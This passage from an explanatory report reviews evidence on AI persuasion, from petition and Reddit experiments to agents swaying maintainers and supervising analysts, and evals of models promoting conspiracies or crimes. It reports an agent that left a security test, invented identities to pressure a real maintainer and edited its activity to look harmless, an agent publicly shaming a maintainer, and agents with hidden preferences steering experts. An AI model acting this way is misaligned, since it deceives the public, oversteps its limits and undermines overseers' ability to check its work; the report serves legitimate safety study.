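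This near doubling seems to describe only the second of the two experiments, which had 9,950 participants. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues found an increase of 19.7 percentage points in that experiment and 12.8 points in the first. The smaller increase is still large, but it makes "doubled" a poor summary of the whole study.

The 21% also shows how cooperative paid participants are. About one in five people signed a petition and gave their name and email address after chatting with a model about something unrelated, such as recycling or fluoride. Far fewer would probably have signed if the petition had arrived by email. A model that adds 20 percentage points in this setting might add much less where hardly anyone would sign without it.

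Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues compared their results with other randomised experiments on petitions, including real campaigns that used face-to-face canvassing or direct messages. The effects of AI were similar to those in the other experiments, and often larger. The comparison is rough because the studies varied a lot, but it suggests that the AI results don't come only from an unusually easy test.

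The choice of tactic made little difference. Across the eight strategies, the increase in signing ranged from 16.2 points for giving facts about the issue to 23.7 points for letting the model choose from all the tactics. Helping people plan when and how they would act added 21.2 points. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues conclude that the main obstacle to using AI this way may be getting people into the conversation, which is close to what the sceptics believe.

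But getting people's attention may be less of an obstacle for petitions than for elections. The models mainly prompted existing supporters to sign, and campaigning organisations often have mailing lists of supporters, so a charity can reach them without having to win the attention of strangers.

### The secret experiment on Reddit

The test closest to real life was also the least ethical. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly posted AI-written comments on r/ChangeMyView, where a "delta" marks a changed mind. *Can AI Change Your View?* describes how it worked:

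1. Software picked out new posts that a model could answer without knowing about events after 2023.
2. It randomly assigned each post to one of three kinds of reply. A generic reply used only the post. A personalised reply also used guesses about the poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model made from their posting history. The third kind came from a version of GPT-4o trained on comments that had earned deltas.
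3. The models wrote 16 possible replies. For the generic and personalised kinds, these came from GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B.
4. Another model compared the replies in a knockout tournament, and an account posted the winner, usually after about 15 minutes.

| Comments | Share that earned a delta | Share of regular users with a lower success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Generic AI | 16.8% | 98.7% |
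| Personalised AI | 18.0% | 99.4% |
| AI trained on successful comments | 9.0% | 88.9% |
| Human users | 2.7% | |

The AI comments were three to six times as successful as human users' comments. Personalisation again made little difference, and the gap between 16.8% and 18.0% could easily be due to chance. The model trained to copy successful comments did worst.

One weakness is that the researchers excluded posts that users later deleted, which cut the sample from 1,061 posts to 478. If people whose minds changed were less likely to delete their posts, this would make the AI look better. But even if none of the deleted posts would have produced a delta, the AI's overall success rate would still be about 7% instead of about 15%, assuming the three groups were the same size, and 7% is more than double the human rate.

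Another problem is that the accounts lied. According to Linch, they posed as a victim of rape, a trauma counsellor who specialised in abuse, and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. An invented personal story may be more convincing than a good argument, so the results don't show how persuasive the models would have been without lying. Linch thinks the lying makes the experiment more realistic, since someone using AI for harm would lie too.

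The people who posted had not agreed to take part, and some may have been confiding in someone who did not exist. The university's ethics committee had approved the study, and a researcher read every comment before it went up, supposedly to catch anything harmful or unethical. These checks failed. The researchers had planned to tell the forum once the experiment ended, but they scrapped the study after a backlash.

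Despite its faults, the experiment is strong evidence that AI can persuade people who are not being paid and do not know they are being watched. It is weaker evidence about the general public, because everyone who posts on r/ChangeMyView is asking strangers to argue with them, and such people are among the most receptive on the internet.

### How long the effects last

Persuasion would matter little outside an experiment if it faded by the next day. The most encouraging result for beneficial uses of AI persuasion comes from a 2024 study by Costello, Pennycook and Rand, in which people talked with GPT-4 about a conspiracy theory they believed. Linch reports that their belief fell by about 20%, for example from 80 to 64 on a 100-point scale, and that the reduction persisted two months later. The study did not compare GPT-4 with human persuaders, but earlier attempts to reduce such beliefs had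 been far less successful.

Effects on political opinions have faded faster.

| Subject | Effect at first | Time until the follow-up | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conspiracy theories | About 20% less belief | 2 months | The reduction persisted |
| US presidential candidates | 2 to 3 points | Over a month | About a third |
| British policies, 19-model study | 9.4 points | 1 month | 36% to 42% |
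| British policies, contest with debaters | About 13 points | 5 to 10 months | A small part |

Faisal's one-month figure for the 19-model study implies that people's views were still 3 to 4 points from where they would otherwise have been. For the presidential candidates, the remaining effect was at most 1 point.

Changes in conspiracy beliefs may last longer because these beliefs often depend on a specific factual mistake. Someone who has learned that steel weakens long before it melts has little reason to forget it, while someone who changes their mind about the minimum wage will keep hearing arguments from the other side. Huxiu also mentions a flaw in the analysis behind the conspiracy research. The flaw may not change the result, but the political studies are probably a safer guide to how quickly political persuasion fades.

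Fading matters less to someone who can choose when to act. A campaign can contact voters in the last few days before an election, and a scammer needs a victim to stay convinced only until the payment goes through. Fading matters more to anyone who wants to change a society's beliefs for years, which would probably take repeated conversations. Nobody knows whether the effects of those conversations would add up. In the quiz experiment by Liu and colleagues, Claude's influence declined as people got more practice with it.

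### How strong is the sceptics' case?

The sceptics are right that sending AI messages to strangers hasn't worked well so far, but their argument is less convincing about hidden uses of AI and assistants people already use.

We mostly know about the campaigns that someone caught. IBTimes UK's *AI Bots Made Up 76% Of Responses In Failed Bid* (October 2026) reported that AI bots had sent 90,835 responses to a British government consultation on tobacco and vaping before officials detected and excluded them. That many responses are easy to notice. The Zurich accounts, by contrast, posted on more than a thousand threads over four months, and the researchers say no user ever suggested that AI had written the comments. If clumsy campaigns are the ones that get caught, a list of caught campaigns will make AI persuasion look less effective than it is.

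This means the failures Tadepalli lists are only weak evidence that AI can't persuade people outside experiments. But a lack of evidence for successful hidden campaigns is not a sign that they exist. If a hidden campaign had a very large effect, someone would probably notice the unexplained swing in opinion.

Some harmful persuasion would never show up in polls. AISI points to reports that state-linked groups have used AI to build false identities and get hired as IT workers in Western companies, which requires convincing a single employer rather than many voters.

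Reach also mostly stops being a problem when people come to the model. Someone who asks an assistant which phone to buy or what a ballot measure would do is already paying attention and wants an answer. Suppose a million people use an assistant, half of them ask it about a coming referendum, and it changes the minds of one in a hundred of those who ask. It would persuade 5,000 people, about three times as many as the texting campaign in the earlier example, despite being only a tenth as persuasive per conversation. Huxiu makes a similar point about AI becoming the single entry point for search, shopping and political information. An agent that works with the same employee every day also has that person's attention.

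Tadepalli would not necessarily disagree, because the argument covers only political and social media persuasion and explicitly excludes an AI that controls a platform. But a developer would take a serious commercial risk by making its assistant favour one side, and users would notice if it answered a request for a recipe with an argument about tax policy. The more plausible danger is a slight bias in answers to questions people were already asking, which would be much harder to spot.

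### What would settle it

The most useful evidence would come from an experiment on real voters that separates reach from persuasiveness:

1. A campaign texts a large random sample of voters and records how many reply.
2. Those who reply are the only ones in the experiment. Software randomly gives them either a chatbot that argues for the campaign's position or one that talks about something unrelated.
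3. A month later, a separate organisation surveys both groups without mentioning the chatbot.

The reply rate would measure reach, and the difference between the groups would measure how well the chatbot persuades people who aren't paid to take part. To detect a 5-point difference in support when opinion is evenly divided, the researchers would need about 1,570 people per group. At a reply rate of 1.7%, that means texting about 185,000 voters, or twice as many if only half of those who replied also answered the survey. A large campaign could easily afford this. Comparing everyone the campaign texted with people it didn't text would take about 340,000 people in each group, even if the chatbot won over a fifth of those who replied.

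To study assistants, researchers could recruit people who agree in advance that their usual assistant may favor one side on some topics over several months. The software would choose the topics and the side at random for each person, and the researchers would explain everything at the end. People who know they are being studied may be more suspicious than ordinary users, so the study would probably underestimate the effect.

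If unpaid voters changed their minds about as much as paid participants do, reach would be the main limit on AI persuasion, and assistants with large audiences would be the greater worry. If the effect almost vanished, the sceptics would be right to doubt the effect itself as well as its reach, and the paid experiments would have measured mostly how cooperative their participants were.

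## Why is persuasion a particular risk in deployed agents?

An agent sometimes needs a person's approval to finish its task, which gives it a reason to persuade people that ordinary chatbots don't have. It can also contact people unasked and keep trying for hours. In July 2026, an agent in a British government test invented several identities to pressure a software maintainer and failed, although nobody had told it to deceive anyone. The evidence that agents can sway the people who supervise them is stronger, but it comes mainly from one small trial in which neither choice was wrong.

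### What an agent adds

In the experiments on policies and petitions, researchers told a chatbot to change someone's mind, and the attempt ended with the conversation. An agent may keep trying after a conversation ends, and it may use persuasion to complete another task. Suppose a company tells an agent to get an overdue invoice paid by Friday, but the customer's accounts clerk has not approved the payment. The agent now needs that approval, and one way to get it is to persuade the clerk. It can email the clerk unprompted, try the clerk's manager if that fails, and send repeated reminders with little extra effort.

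Persistence matters because an agent may need only one person to agree. If everyone it contacts has the same independent chance p of giving in, its chance of persuading at least one of n people is:

**chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ**

In the earlier texting example, the chatbot persuaded 0.17% of the voters it contacted, a poor result for a campaign. But an agent that needed to persuade only one person, with the same success rate, would have about a 16% chance of succeeding after contacting 100 people and 82% after contacting 1,000. Low reply rates are a good reason to doubt that AI messages can swing an election, but they are much less reassuring when an agent needs only one person.

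The formula probably exaggerates the danger in practice. Far fewer people would hand over a password than change their mind about a policy, and one suspicious employee can warn all the others. There are also often only a few people worth asking. A small software project might have two maintainers, who decide which changes to accept, so an agent cannot try thousands of other people if they refuse. It can, however, approach the same maintainer again under another name.

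Persuasion by an agent can lead to harm in three ways:

| Route | Who chooses to persuade | Target | In the invoice example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directed persuasion | A person | Anyone that person picks | The company tells the agent to frighten the clerk with talk of lawsuits |
| Persuasion as a means to a task | The agent | Whoever stands between it and its goal | The agent, told only to get the invoice paid, fakes a message from the clerk's manager |
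| Influence over supervisors | Possibly nobody | The people who check its work | The agent suggests suing, gives only the reasons in favour, and its own boss agrees |

A developer can train a model to refuse an instruction to frighten the clerk, but in the other two cases the model receives no such instruction to refuse.

### When someone tells the agent to persuade

Most experiments have tested directed persuasion, since researchers nearly always tell the model what to argue for. An agent mainly reduces the amount of work involved. Someone who wants to deceive a thousand people no longer has to find them, write to them and keep track of the conversations.

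People also have ordinary reasons to send an agent to argue for them. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, Claude interviewed volunteers about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what price, and how they wanted their agent to negotiate. Each volunteer's answers became instructions for an agent, which bargained with the other agents in a workplace chat service. The volunteers then exchanged the real goods.

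Some volunteers had an agent that ran on Opus, and others had one that ran on Haiku, a weaker model. The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals* reports a clear price gap between the two groups, yet they rated the fairness of their deals almost identically, at 4.05 with Opus and 4.06 with Haiku. Of 28 people who had both kinds of agent in different runs, 17 preferred the run with Opus and 11 the run with Haiku, a split that chance could easily produce.

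The agents were bargaining with each other, so this does not show that they can persuade people. But people who leave the bargaining to an agent see only the result, so they can't tell when the other side is pushing hard, as they could in person. Anthropic similarly concludes that people with weaker agents could lose out without knowing it.

### The July 2026 incident

The clearest case of an agent using persuasion to pursue its task comes from AISI, which tests whether models can carry out cyberattacks. In July 2026, it ran a security challenge for agents on simulated computer networks 122 times with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents left the exercise and took a total of 19 actions against real people and organisations on the internet, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026).

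In the most serious sequence, an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get harmful code into a real open-source project, one whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. A human maintainer had to approve the change, and the agent went about this in several steps:

1. It researched the project's maintainers.
2. It created several false identities and used them to press a maintainer to accept the code.
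3. When someone challenged the code in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless.
4. It considered starting again under a new identity.

The agent also sent messages and files directly to people to get them to run harmful code.

None of this worked: the maintainer refused the change, and a member of the public was suspicious of the code and opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI found no resulting harm. The behaviour began on 25 July. On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test system and stopped every run within an hour.

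The false identities were deception under any of the definitions discussed earlier. They made it seem that several people wanted the change, which a maintainer may reasonably take as a sign that it is useful.

The incident is better evidence of what agents will try than of what they can achieve. AISI had asked the agent to solve a security challenge, and AISI concluded that the deception was a by-product of pursuing that goal. The persuasion experiments could not have shown this, because the researchers instructed the models to persuade. A model of the same period could beat champion debaters on British policy, yet this agent could not get a maintainer to accept one piece of code. Participants in an experiment lose nothing by changing their minds, but a maintainer has good reason to be suspicious because accepting bad code may harm everyone who uses the project.

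### How much did the test conditions matter?

AISI had given the agents open access to the internet and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks because it wanted to measure the most the models could do. It had not told the agents to leave real people alone. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the agent to conclude it could not solve the challenge without going beyond the intended task. The public cannot buy these models in the configurations AISI used.

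The mistake does not fully explain the behavior, since in some runs agents acted this way even when they had everything they needed to solve the challenge properly. The missing instruction seems a weaker excuse, because a company that asks an agent to get an invoice paid would not normally think to tell it not to invent colleagues.

AISI also does not know when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people, or how far it believed everything was part of the test. If it took the maintainer for a fictional character, the incident is weaker evidence that it would willingly deceive people. But the maintainer would have faced the same pressure either way, and a deployed agent might make the same mistake.

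Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other 2, both in a single run. That implies unsanctioned behaviour in 9 of 43 runs (21%) for Mythos 5, 1 of 35 (3%) for GPT-5.6 Sol, and none of 44 for the other five models. These rates call for caution because the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind. A single agent may therefore have set off several of the ten cases. Only some of the 19 actions involved persuading anyone, and AISI says it cannot tell how likely such behaviour is elsewhere.

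AISI admits that several attempts came close to succeeding and that the outcome depended on human vigilance. Muncaster (2026), in *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*, quotes a similar warning from Ollie Whitehouse of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre that detecting incidents afterwards will not be enough. Both points are fair, since the agents had been active for three days before AISI noticed. Still, human judgement stopped the attempts that mattered most.

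### A maintainer attacked in public

AISI found no clear indication of similar activity outside tests, though an earlier case comes fairly close. In February 2026, Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of the charting software Matplotlib, rejected code from an AI agent. The agent then published a blog post attacking him by name and accusing him of prejudice and gatekeeping. Shambaugh saw this as an attempt to shame him into accepting the code. He did not give in, and the agent later posted an apology.

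This was social pressure on a real person in ordinary use, but it differs from the July incident. The agent had offered an ordinary improvement, not harmful code, and it attacked Shambaugh openly instead of posing as a crowd of supporters. It is also harder to know who was responsible. AISI could read its agents' transcripts, but Shambaugh did not know who had set up the agent or how closely that person was directing it. If its owner had encouraged the attack, this would be directed persuasion instead.

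In both cases the target maintained open-source software, probably because maintainers decide whether to accept strangers' work, do so in public, and can be contacted by anyone. Other people who approve or reject requests from outsiders, such as loan officers or journal editors, might also become targets.

Such pressure may sometimes succeed unnoticed, as influence campaigns may, so two failures do not show that it always fails. But many hidden successes seem unlikely, because harmful code in a popular project has a fair chance of being found eventually.

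### Anthropic's trial with 50 analysts

Neither maintainer had any reason to trust the agent, but people who supervise an agent may have worked with it all day and found it useful. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (27 October 2026) describes the usual assumption that experts who hand work to an agent still make the decisions that matter.

Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested this assumption in a randomised trial in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*. They recruited 50 practitioners of causal inference, the methods for working out what causes what without running an experiment. Each person worked with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, for about an hour.

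The analysts had to advise an invented farming cooperative on whether to expand or end a programme of subsidised advice for farmers. 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026), a Chinese news article, explains that the board wanted a productivity rise of about 3% to 4% but had not said how to measure it. To produce an estimate, the analysts had to make four decisions, each with two defensible options.

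| Decision | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | Crop yield per hectare | Crop yield per unit of operating cost |
| Method | Compare changes before and after farms enrolled | Compare farms directly, with statistical adjustments |
| Farms covered | Only those that enrolled | All members |
| Weighting | Every farm counts equally | Larger producers count for more |

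For each decision, a coin flip determined which option the analyst's agent would favour, and a fifth flip determined which final recommendation it would favour. The agent had hidden instructions to make the best honest case for its side. It was not allowed to falsify data, and it had to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it (KIberblick, *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken*, 2026).

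The analysts chose the option their agent favoured 86% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. Analysts were therefore 72 percentage points more likely to choose an option when their agent favoured it than when their agent opposed it (86% versus about 14%).

The sample was small, with 50 people making four decisions each, but the result is large enough that this hardly matters. Even if each person's decisions were so alike that they counted as only one, the margin of error would be about 10 points, and the true figure would still be far above 50%.

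Among analysts who had already taken a side before the agent gave its view, 60% switched when it disagreed with them and about 7% switched when it agreed, a difference of 53 points. Herdağdelen and colleagues also found that experience, education, self-rated expertise and trust in AI did not reliably protect people. But with only 50 participants, they could easily have missed a moderate benefit from experience.

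### The final recommendation

The agent had much less direct effect on the final recommendation, which its preference moved by 17 percentage points (p = 0.069). If the preference had no effect, a gap at least this big would appear about 7% of the time, which is above the usual 5% limit. The margin of error is roughly 18 points, so the true effect could be anything from zero to about 35 points. The trial was too small to tell whether the agent influenced this step.

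KIberblick reports that the researchers warn against taking much comfort from that. The four earlier coin flips alone correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations to expand or end the programme, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common answer. This happened because each analytical decision could move the estimate by several percentage points, and the board's threshold was only 3% to 4%. By the time an analyst wrote a recommendation, the agent's earlier suggestions had affected which side of the threshold the estimate fell on.

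The 82% is less reliable than the 86% because it comes from an exploratory analysis with about three people for each of the 16 possible combinations of four coin flips. It also excludes anyone who recommended a compromise, such as a one-year trial.

The findings of Herdağdelen and colleagues call for caution for other reasons too. They registered their analysis plan only after 17 people had started, and they used a single task with invented data. Just under a third of the analysts had at most two years' professional experience. The analysts knew the methods but not the subject, and someone who had spent a decade evaluating farm programmes would probably have had firmer views about how to measure productivity.

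### Did the analysts know?

Afterwards, 77% of the analysts repeated at least one of the agent's arguments when they explained their choices, some of them almost word for word. Only 15% mentioned the agent in their answers, and 52% rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. None of the analysts suspected that someone had assigned the agent its preferences.

Still, the analysts' failure to mention the agent is weak evidence that they were unaware of its influence. People often repeat an argument they learned from a colleague or a textbook without naming the source, especially when asked why they made a choice rather than where they got the idea. The analysts also remembered most of their decisions correctly. Turner (2026) concludes more modestly in *AI advice and expert judgment* that asking people how much they relied on AI gives an incomplete picture of its influence, and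 the trial supports this conclusion well.

Experts misjudged what influenced them long before they had AI agents. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, describes an experiment in which estate agents with an average of seven to nine years' experience valued homes after seeing listing prices that researchers had manipulated. The prices influenced their valuations as much as they influenced students' valuations. The students admitted this influence, but the estate agents mostly said they had relied on the property and their professional judgement.

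### Why human approval might not protect anyone

A common answer to the risks of agents is to require a person to approve important actions. The argument against relying on this goes as follows:

1. Approval protects people only if the approver would refuse a bad proposal.
2. The approver usually learns about the proposal from the agent, which also chooses what to leave out.
3. Experts tend to adopt the option that their agent favours, and may regard the decision as their own.
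4. A signature may therefore show only what the agent preferred.

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 proposals and 50 of them are bad. An independent reviewer who approves 90% of the good ones and 20% of the bad ones lets through 855 good proposals and 10 bad ones, so about 1% of the approved proposals are bad. A reviewer whom the agent has swayed approves 90% of both kinds, which lets through 855 good proposals and 45 bad ones. Now 5% of the approved proposals are bad, the same share as with no review. The overall approval rate rises only from 86.5% to 90%, so a manager who looked only at that rate would hardly notice that the review had stopped working.

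The trial contained no bad proposals, so it does not show that real reviewers are like the second one. Both options were always defensible, and the agent was honest. Perhaps the analysts would have objected if it had suggested something foolish. The hidden-goal experiment by Sabour and colleagues is more worrying on this point because GPT-4o did steer people towards harmful options, but those were ordinary people making imaginary choices. A better test would plant errors in the work of professionals. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) used this design in education. It gave experts identical student work with a deliberately wrong score, attributed to either a person or an AI, and measured how they revised the score.

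The July incident supports human approval, because the maintainer refused the agent's request. The maintainer had not worked with the agent and probably knew nothing about the code except what was in front of them, whereas the analysts had spent an hour with an agent that was doing useful work for them. Approval may therefore be a much better safeguard when the approver isn't involved in the work, but the two situations differ in too many ways for us to be sure.

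Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, make a broader case against the way companies use human oversight today. They argue that guidelines and on-screen messages tell users to audit an agent's output but give them almost no means of doing so. They also argue that long use of automated systems weakens the skills supervisors need. If so, an approver who does well in the first month may do worse after a year.

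There is some support for this. The Transmitter describes a study of 50 professional mammogram readers in which the six most skilled became worse at detecting difficult cancers when they used a computer aid. But six people is a very small sample, and the result is about the effect of using the aid, not a loss of skill over time.

Practice might also help people learn when to distrust an AI, as it may have done in the quiz experiment by Liu and colleagues. But an analyst choosing between two defensible methods has less chance to learn this, because neither choice turns out to be wrong. An hour-long trial can't show which effect would be stronger.

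### Was it persuasion, or just easier?

The trial can't show whether the analysts accepted the agent's suggestions because they were convinced or because it was easier. The agent was doing the programming, so accepting its suggestion was probably the quickest way to get on with the task. In 39% of the decisions, the analysts neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. They may never have thought about the question in those cases, so it is a stretch to say that the agent persuaded them. Herdağdelen and colleagues say only that people were "persuaded or went along".

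The agent also spoke first in 77% of the decisions, before the analyst had taken a side. KIberblick compares this to anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first number or proposal mentioned. The listing prices swayed the estate agents without any argument, so some of the analysts' agreement may have had little to do with how well the agent argued.

The best evidence of real persuasion is that 60% of people gave up a position they had already stated when the agent disagreed. Convenience could still play a part, because arguing with the agent takes longer than giving in. The repeated arguments are more ambiguous, because some analysts may have found them convincing and others may have just needed something to write when the researchers asked for a reason.

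A larger trial could separate these explanations by randomly varying whether the agent argues for an option and whether it has already written the code for that option. If agreement stayed high when the agent wrote the code but gave no arguments, convenience would be the main cause. If agreement stayed high when the agent argued but the code for both options was ready, persuasion would be the main cause. To distinguish 86% agreement from 70%, the trial would need about 100 decisions in each of the four groups. This would take about 100 people in total if each made four independent decisions, and more if one person's decisions tended to be alike.

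An approver who agrees out of convenience is no better a safeguard than one who agrees because of a clever argument. Their reason for agreeing matters more when choosing a remedy. Herdağdelen and colleagues suggest that agents could present the strongest argument for each option, or ask for the expert's view before giving their own. Presenting arguments for each option might do little for people who are in a hurry and won't read them.

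### Was it reasonable to follow the agent?

The strongest defence of the analysts is that they did nothing wrong. They had two defensible options, and an honest, competent assistant recommended one of them. A busy professional who takes a good colleague's advice in that situation acts sensibly, and nobody would call the colleague a manipulator.

The quality of the work supports this defence. Herdağdelen and colleagues found serious flaws in method or code in 6% of the analyses done with the agent, compared with 55% of those done without it. Analysts who used the agent also finished faster, in a median of 65 minutes instead of 90. If a supervisor distrusted everything the agent proposed, the harm from additional ordinary mistakes might outweigh the gain in independence.

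The comparison is rough. Only 11 people worked without the agent, so the 55% is 6 people. According to 新智元, those 11 chose to work without AI rather than being assigned at random, so they may have differed from the others in skill or effort. The gap is too large to be plausibly due to chance, and an agent that programs well may well prevent many programming mistakes, but the figures are not a reliable measure of how many errors it prevents.

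Reducing errors also doesn't resolve the concern about judgement. As Turner points out, an analysis can be free of mistakes and still rest on choices its author barely considered. A coin flip would have partly determined whether the cooperative's board received a sound report that recommended expanding the programme or an equally sound one that recommended ending it. The board was paying for an expert's view of which measure suited its farms, and the coin flip contained no information about that.

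The defence is weakest when many people use the same agent. A coin flip decided which side the agent favoured in the trial, but agents still tend to favour particular options outside it. When the researchers didn't assign the agent a side, it chose the same five options in 91% of runs. Suppose ten teams study the same question and one decision is a toss-up. If each team decides independently, all ten will agree about once in 500 times. If each follows the same agent 86% of the time, all ten will side with the agent more than one time in five. A reader would probably take their agreement as strong confirmation, even though it came mostly from one model's default.

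## What limits have developers and governments set, and do they work?

Developers can train a model not to argue for falsehoods or crimes, and some have largely succeeded, but this protection varies between companies and can disappear from one release to the next. Company policies also differ. Google DeepMind has set a threshold for harmful manipulation, while OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a separate risk in April 2025. These limits do little to stop a model from misleading people with true statements, or an agent from persuading people when nobody told it to.

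### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

Persuasive models would need fewer limits if true claims were much easier to argue for than false ones. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their confidence that it was true, from 0 to 100. Only those who answered between 25 and 75 could continue. A model was then randomly assigned to argue for or against the theory, and afterward the participant rated their confidence again.

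The first three of the four experiments used GPT-4o. In the first two, its instructions allowed it to invent evidence.

| Version of GPT-4o | People | Change in belief after promotion | Change in belief after debunking | False claims when promoting | False claims when debunking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | 1,092 | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% | 11.8% |
| Standard | 814 | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% | 4.5% |
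| Standard, told to be accurate | 818 | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% | 4.0% |

In the first two experiments, GPT-4o was on average about as good at promoting the theories as at debunking them, even though an automated fact-check rated 91% of the theories false. OpenAI's safeguards made little difference. Standard GPT-4o tried to promote the theory in 97% of conversations, the same share as a version that FAR.AI, an AI safety research group, had trained to ignore its safeguards.

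The experiments had no control group, so these figures are before-and-after changes. That probably matters little, because people in earlier experiments hardly changed their beliefs after chatting with a model about an unrelated topic.

The truth did have an advantage in two less obvious ways. In the first experiment, debunking moved 16% of people by at least 40 points, while promotion moved only 7% that far. In the fourth experiment, participants also wrote an imaginary social media post before and after the conversation. Debunking cut the share who would post in support of the theory by about 24 percentage points, while promotion raised it by less than 9 points, even with the models best at changing beliefs. People may be more careful about what they say in public than about what they privately believe.

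Corrections also worked. After a model promoted a theory, participants learned that the model might have lied, and a second model then rebutted its false claims. Belief in the theory fell by 19 points in the first experiment and 15 in the second, which left people slightly more sceptical than at the start.

This is encouraging, but the conditions were ideal. The correction came within minutes, from a model with access to the whole earlier conversation. Someone who uses AI to spread a conspiracy theory won't arrange a correction afterwards. Participants also gave their final rating straight after the correction, so the experiments can't show whether a correction would work as well on a belief someone had held for months.

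### Two safeguards that worked

In the third experiment, Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. Promotion became much weaker, while debunking worked about as well as before.

The instruction seems to have worked in two ways. In about 15% of the promotion conversations, GPT-4o did not argue for the theory, often because the facts it presented led it to argue against the theory instead, and belief fell by 14 points. In the rest, GPT-4o argued for the theory but had only 64% of the standard version's effect. Costello and colleagues mostly credit the failures to comply, but a rough calculation suggests that the weaker arguments mattered more. If GPT-4o had complied every time, the effect would have been about 64% of the standard version's 11.9 points, or 7.6 points. Weaker arguments therefore explain about 4.3 points of the 7.3-point drop in the effect,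 and the failures to comply explain the other 3.

An instruction like this protects people only if whoever sets up the chatbot wants it to be honest. A propagandist would leave it out, so the developer has to build honesty into the model. The fourth experiment suggests that OpenAI had done this by the time it released GPT-5.2. The experiment randomly assigned 1,272 people to one of four newer models, whose instructions again allowed them to invent evidence.

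| Model told to promote the theory | Conversations in which it tried | False claims | Change in belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 40.7% | +23.2 |
| Grok 4 | 94% | 82.1% | +20.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 88.6% | +16.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 21% | 3.6% | −14.0 |

GPT-5.2 openly refused only 15.6% of the time. In 62.5% of conversations, it argued against the theory it had been told to promote, which is why belief in it fell.

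Of the three models that complied, Claude made the fewest false claims and had the largest effect, while Gemini made the most false claims and had the smallest effect. Three models are too few to establish a pattern, but the result fits the 19-model study's finding that telling a model to invent facts did not make it more persuasive.

These three models also raised belief further than GPT-4o had, which might reflect progress between generations. But the comparison is poor because the newer models wrote about twice as much per conversation as standard GPT-4o, and their participants were more than ten years younger on average.

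### Will models argue for crimes?

Researchers can't ethically test whether a model could recruit real people to a terrorist group, but they can test whether it would try. FAR.AI's Attempt to Persuade Eval, described in *It's the Thought that Counts* (2025), covers 600 topics in six categories, from harmless opinions about cake to terrorism. It works as follows:

1. The researchers give a model a statement and tell it to persuade a user to agree.
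2. A second model plays the user, who replies with doubts.
3. A third model judges whether each of the persuader's messages is a real attempt to persuade.

GPT-4o's measured attempt rate on the clearly harmful topics ranged from 56% to 74%, depending on which of five judges scored it and which model played the user. That range is too wide to rank two similar models, but it shows that GPT-4o often tried to persuade the user.

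The test exposed a gap in safety training. Leading models nearly always refused to help with a crime, but many complied when told to persuade another person to commit it. GPT-4o-mini, for example, argued for using a wrench to attack strangers in a crowd, according to FAR.AI's *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics*. Even Claude Opus 4, one of the more cautious models, tried to persuade in around 30% of the worst cases.

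FAR.AI told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic about these results. It reports in *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* that newer versions of all three companies' models then made far fewer attempts. Outside testing may therefore have worked as a safeguard, although the companies might have made the same changes anyway.

The improvement did not last at Google. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, February 2026) found that GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 almost never argued for clearly harmful acts, while Gemini 3 Pro did so nearly every time, up from 35% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. When the researchers removed two sentences that might have encouraged it, including one that called the exchange a research study, Gemini 3 Pro still complied 75% of the time.

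Gemini 3 Pro's result also depended on its reasoning setting. It tried to persuade in about 90% of cases on the low setting and about 25% on the high one, so the headline finding seems to describe the low setting. This is one of the few clear signs that reasoning affects persuasion, though it changed how often the model tried to persuade, not how well it did so. Perhaps more reasoning makes a model more likely to identify what it is being asked to do. The setting made no difference to GPT-5.1 or Claude Opus 4.5, whose attempt rates were already close to zero.

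Models that refuse to promote crimes may still promote falsehoods. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 refused only 15% to 20% of requests about conspiracy theories and undermining human control of AI. In the conspiracy experiment, which tested their successors, GPT-5.2 mostly refused to promote the theory, while Claude Opus 4.6 nearly always promoted it. The two tests used different prompts, which may explain part of the change from the earlier models. For instance, GPT-5.2 may have refused because the prompt said it could invent evidence, and it might have complied more often if asked only for a one-sided case.

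### Why OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion

The Preparedness Framework is OpenAI's policy for handling dangerous abilities in its models. In the first version, OpenAI tracked persuasion alongside cybersecurity, model autonomy, and chemical, biological and nuclear threats. In April 2025, OpenAI announced in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* that it would handle persuasion outside the framework.

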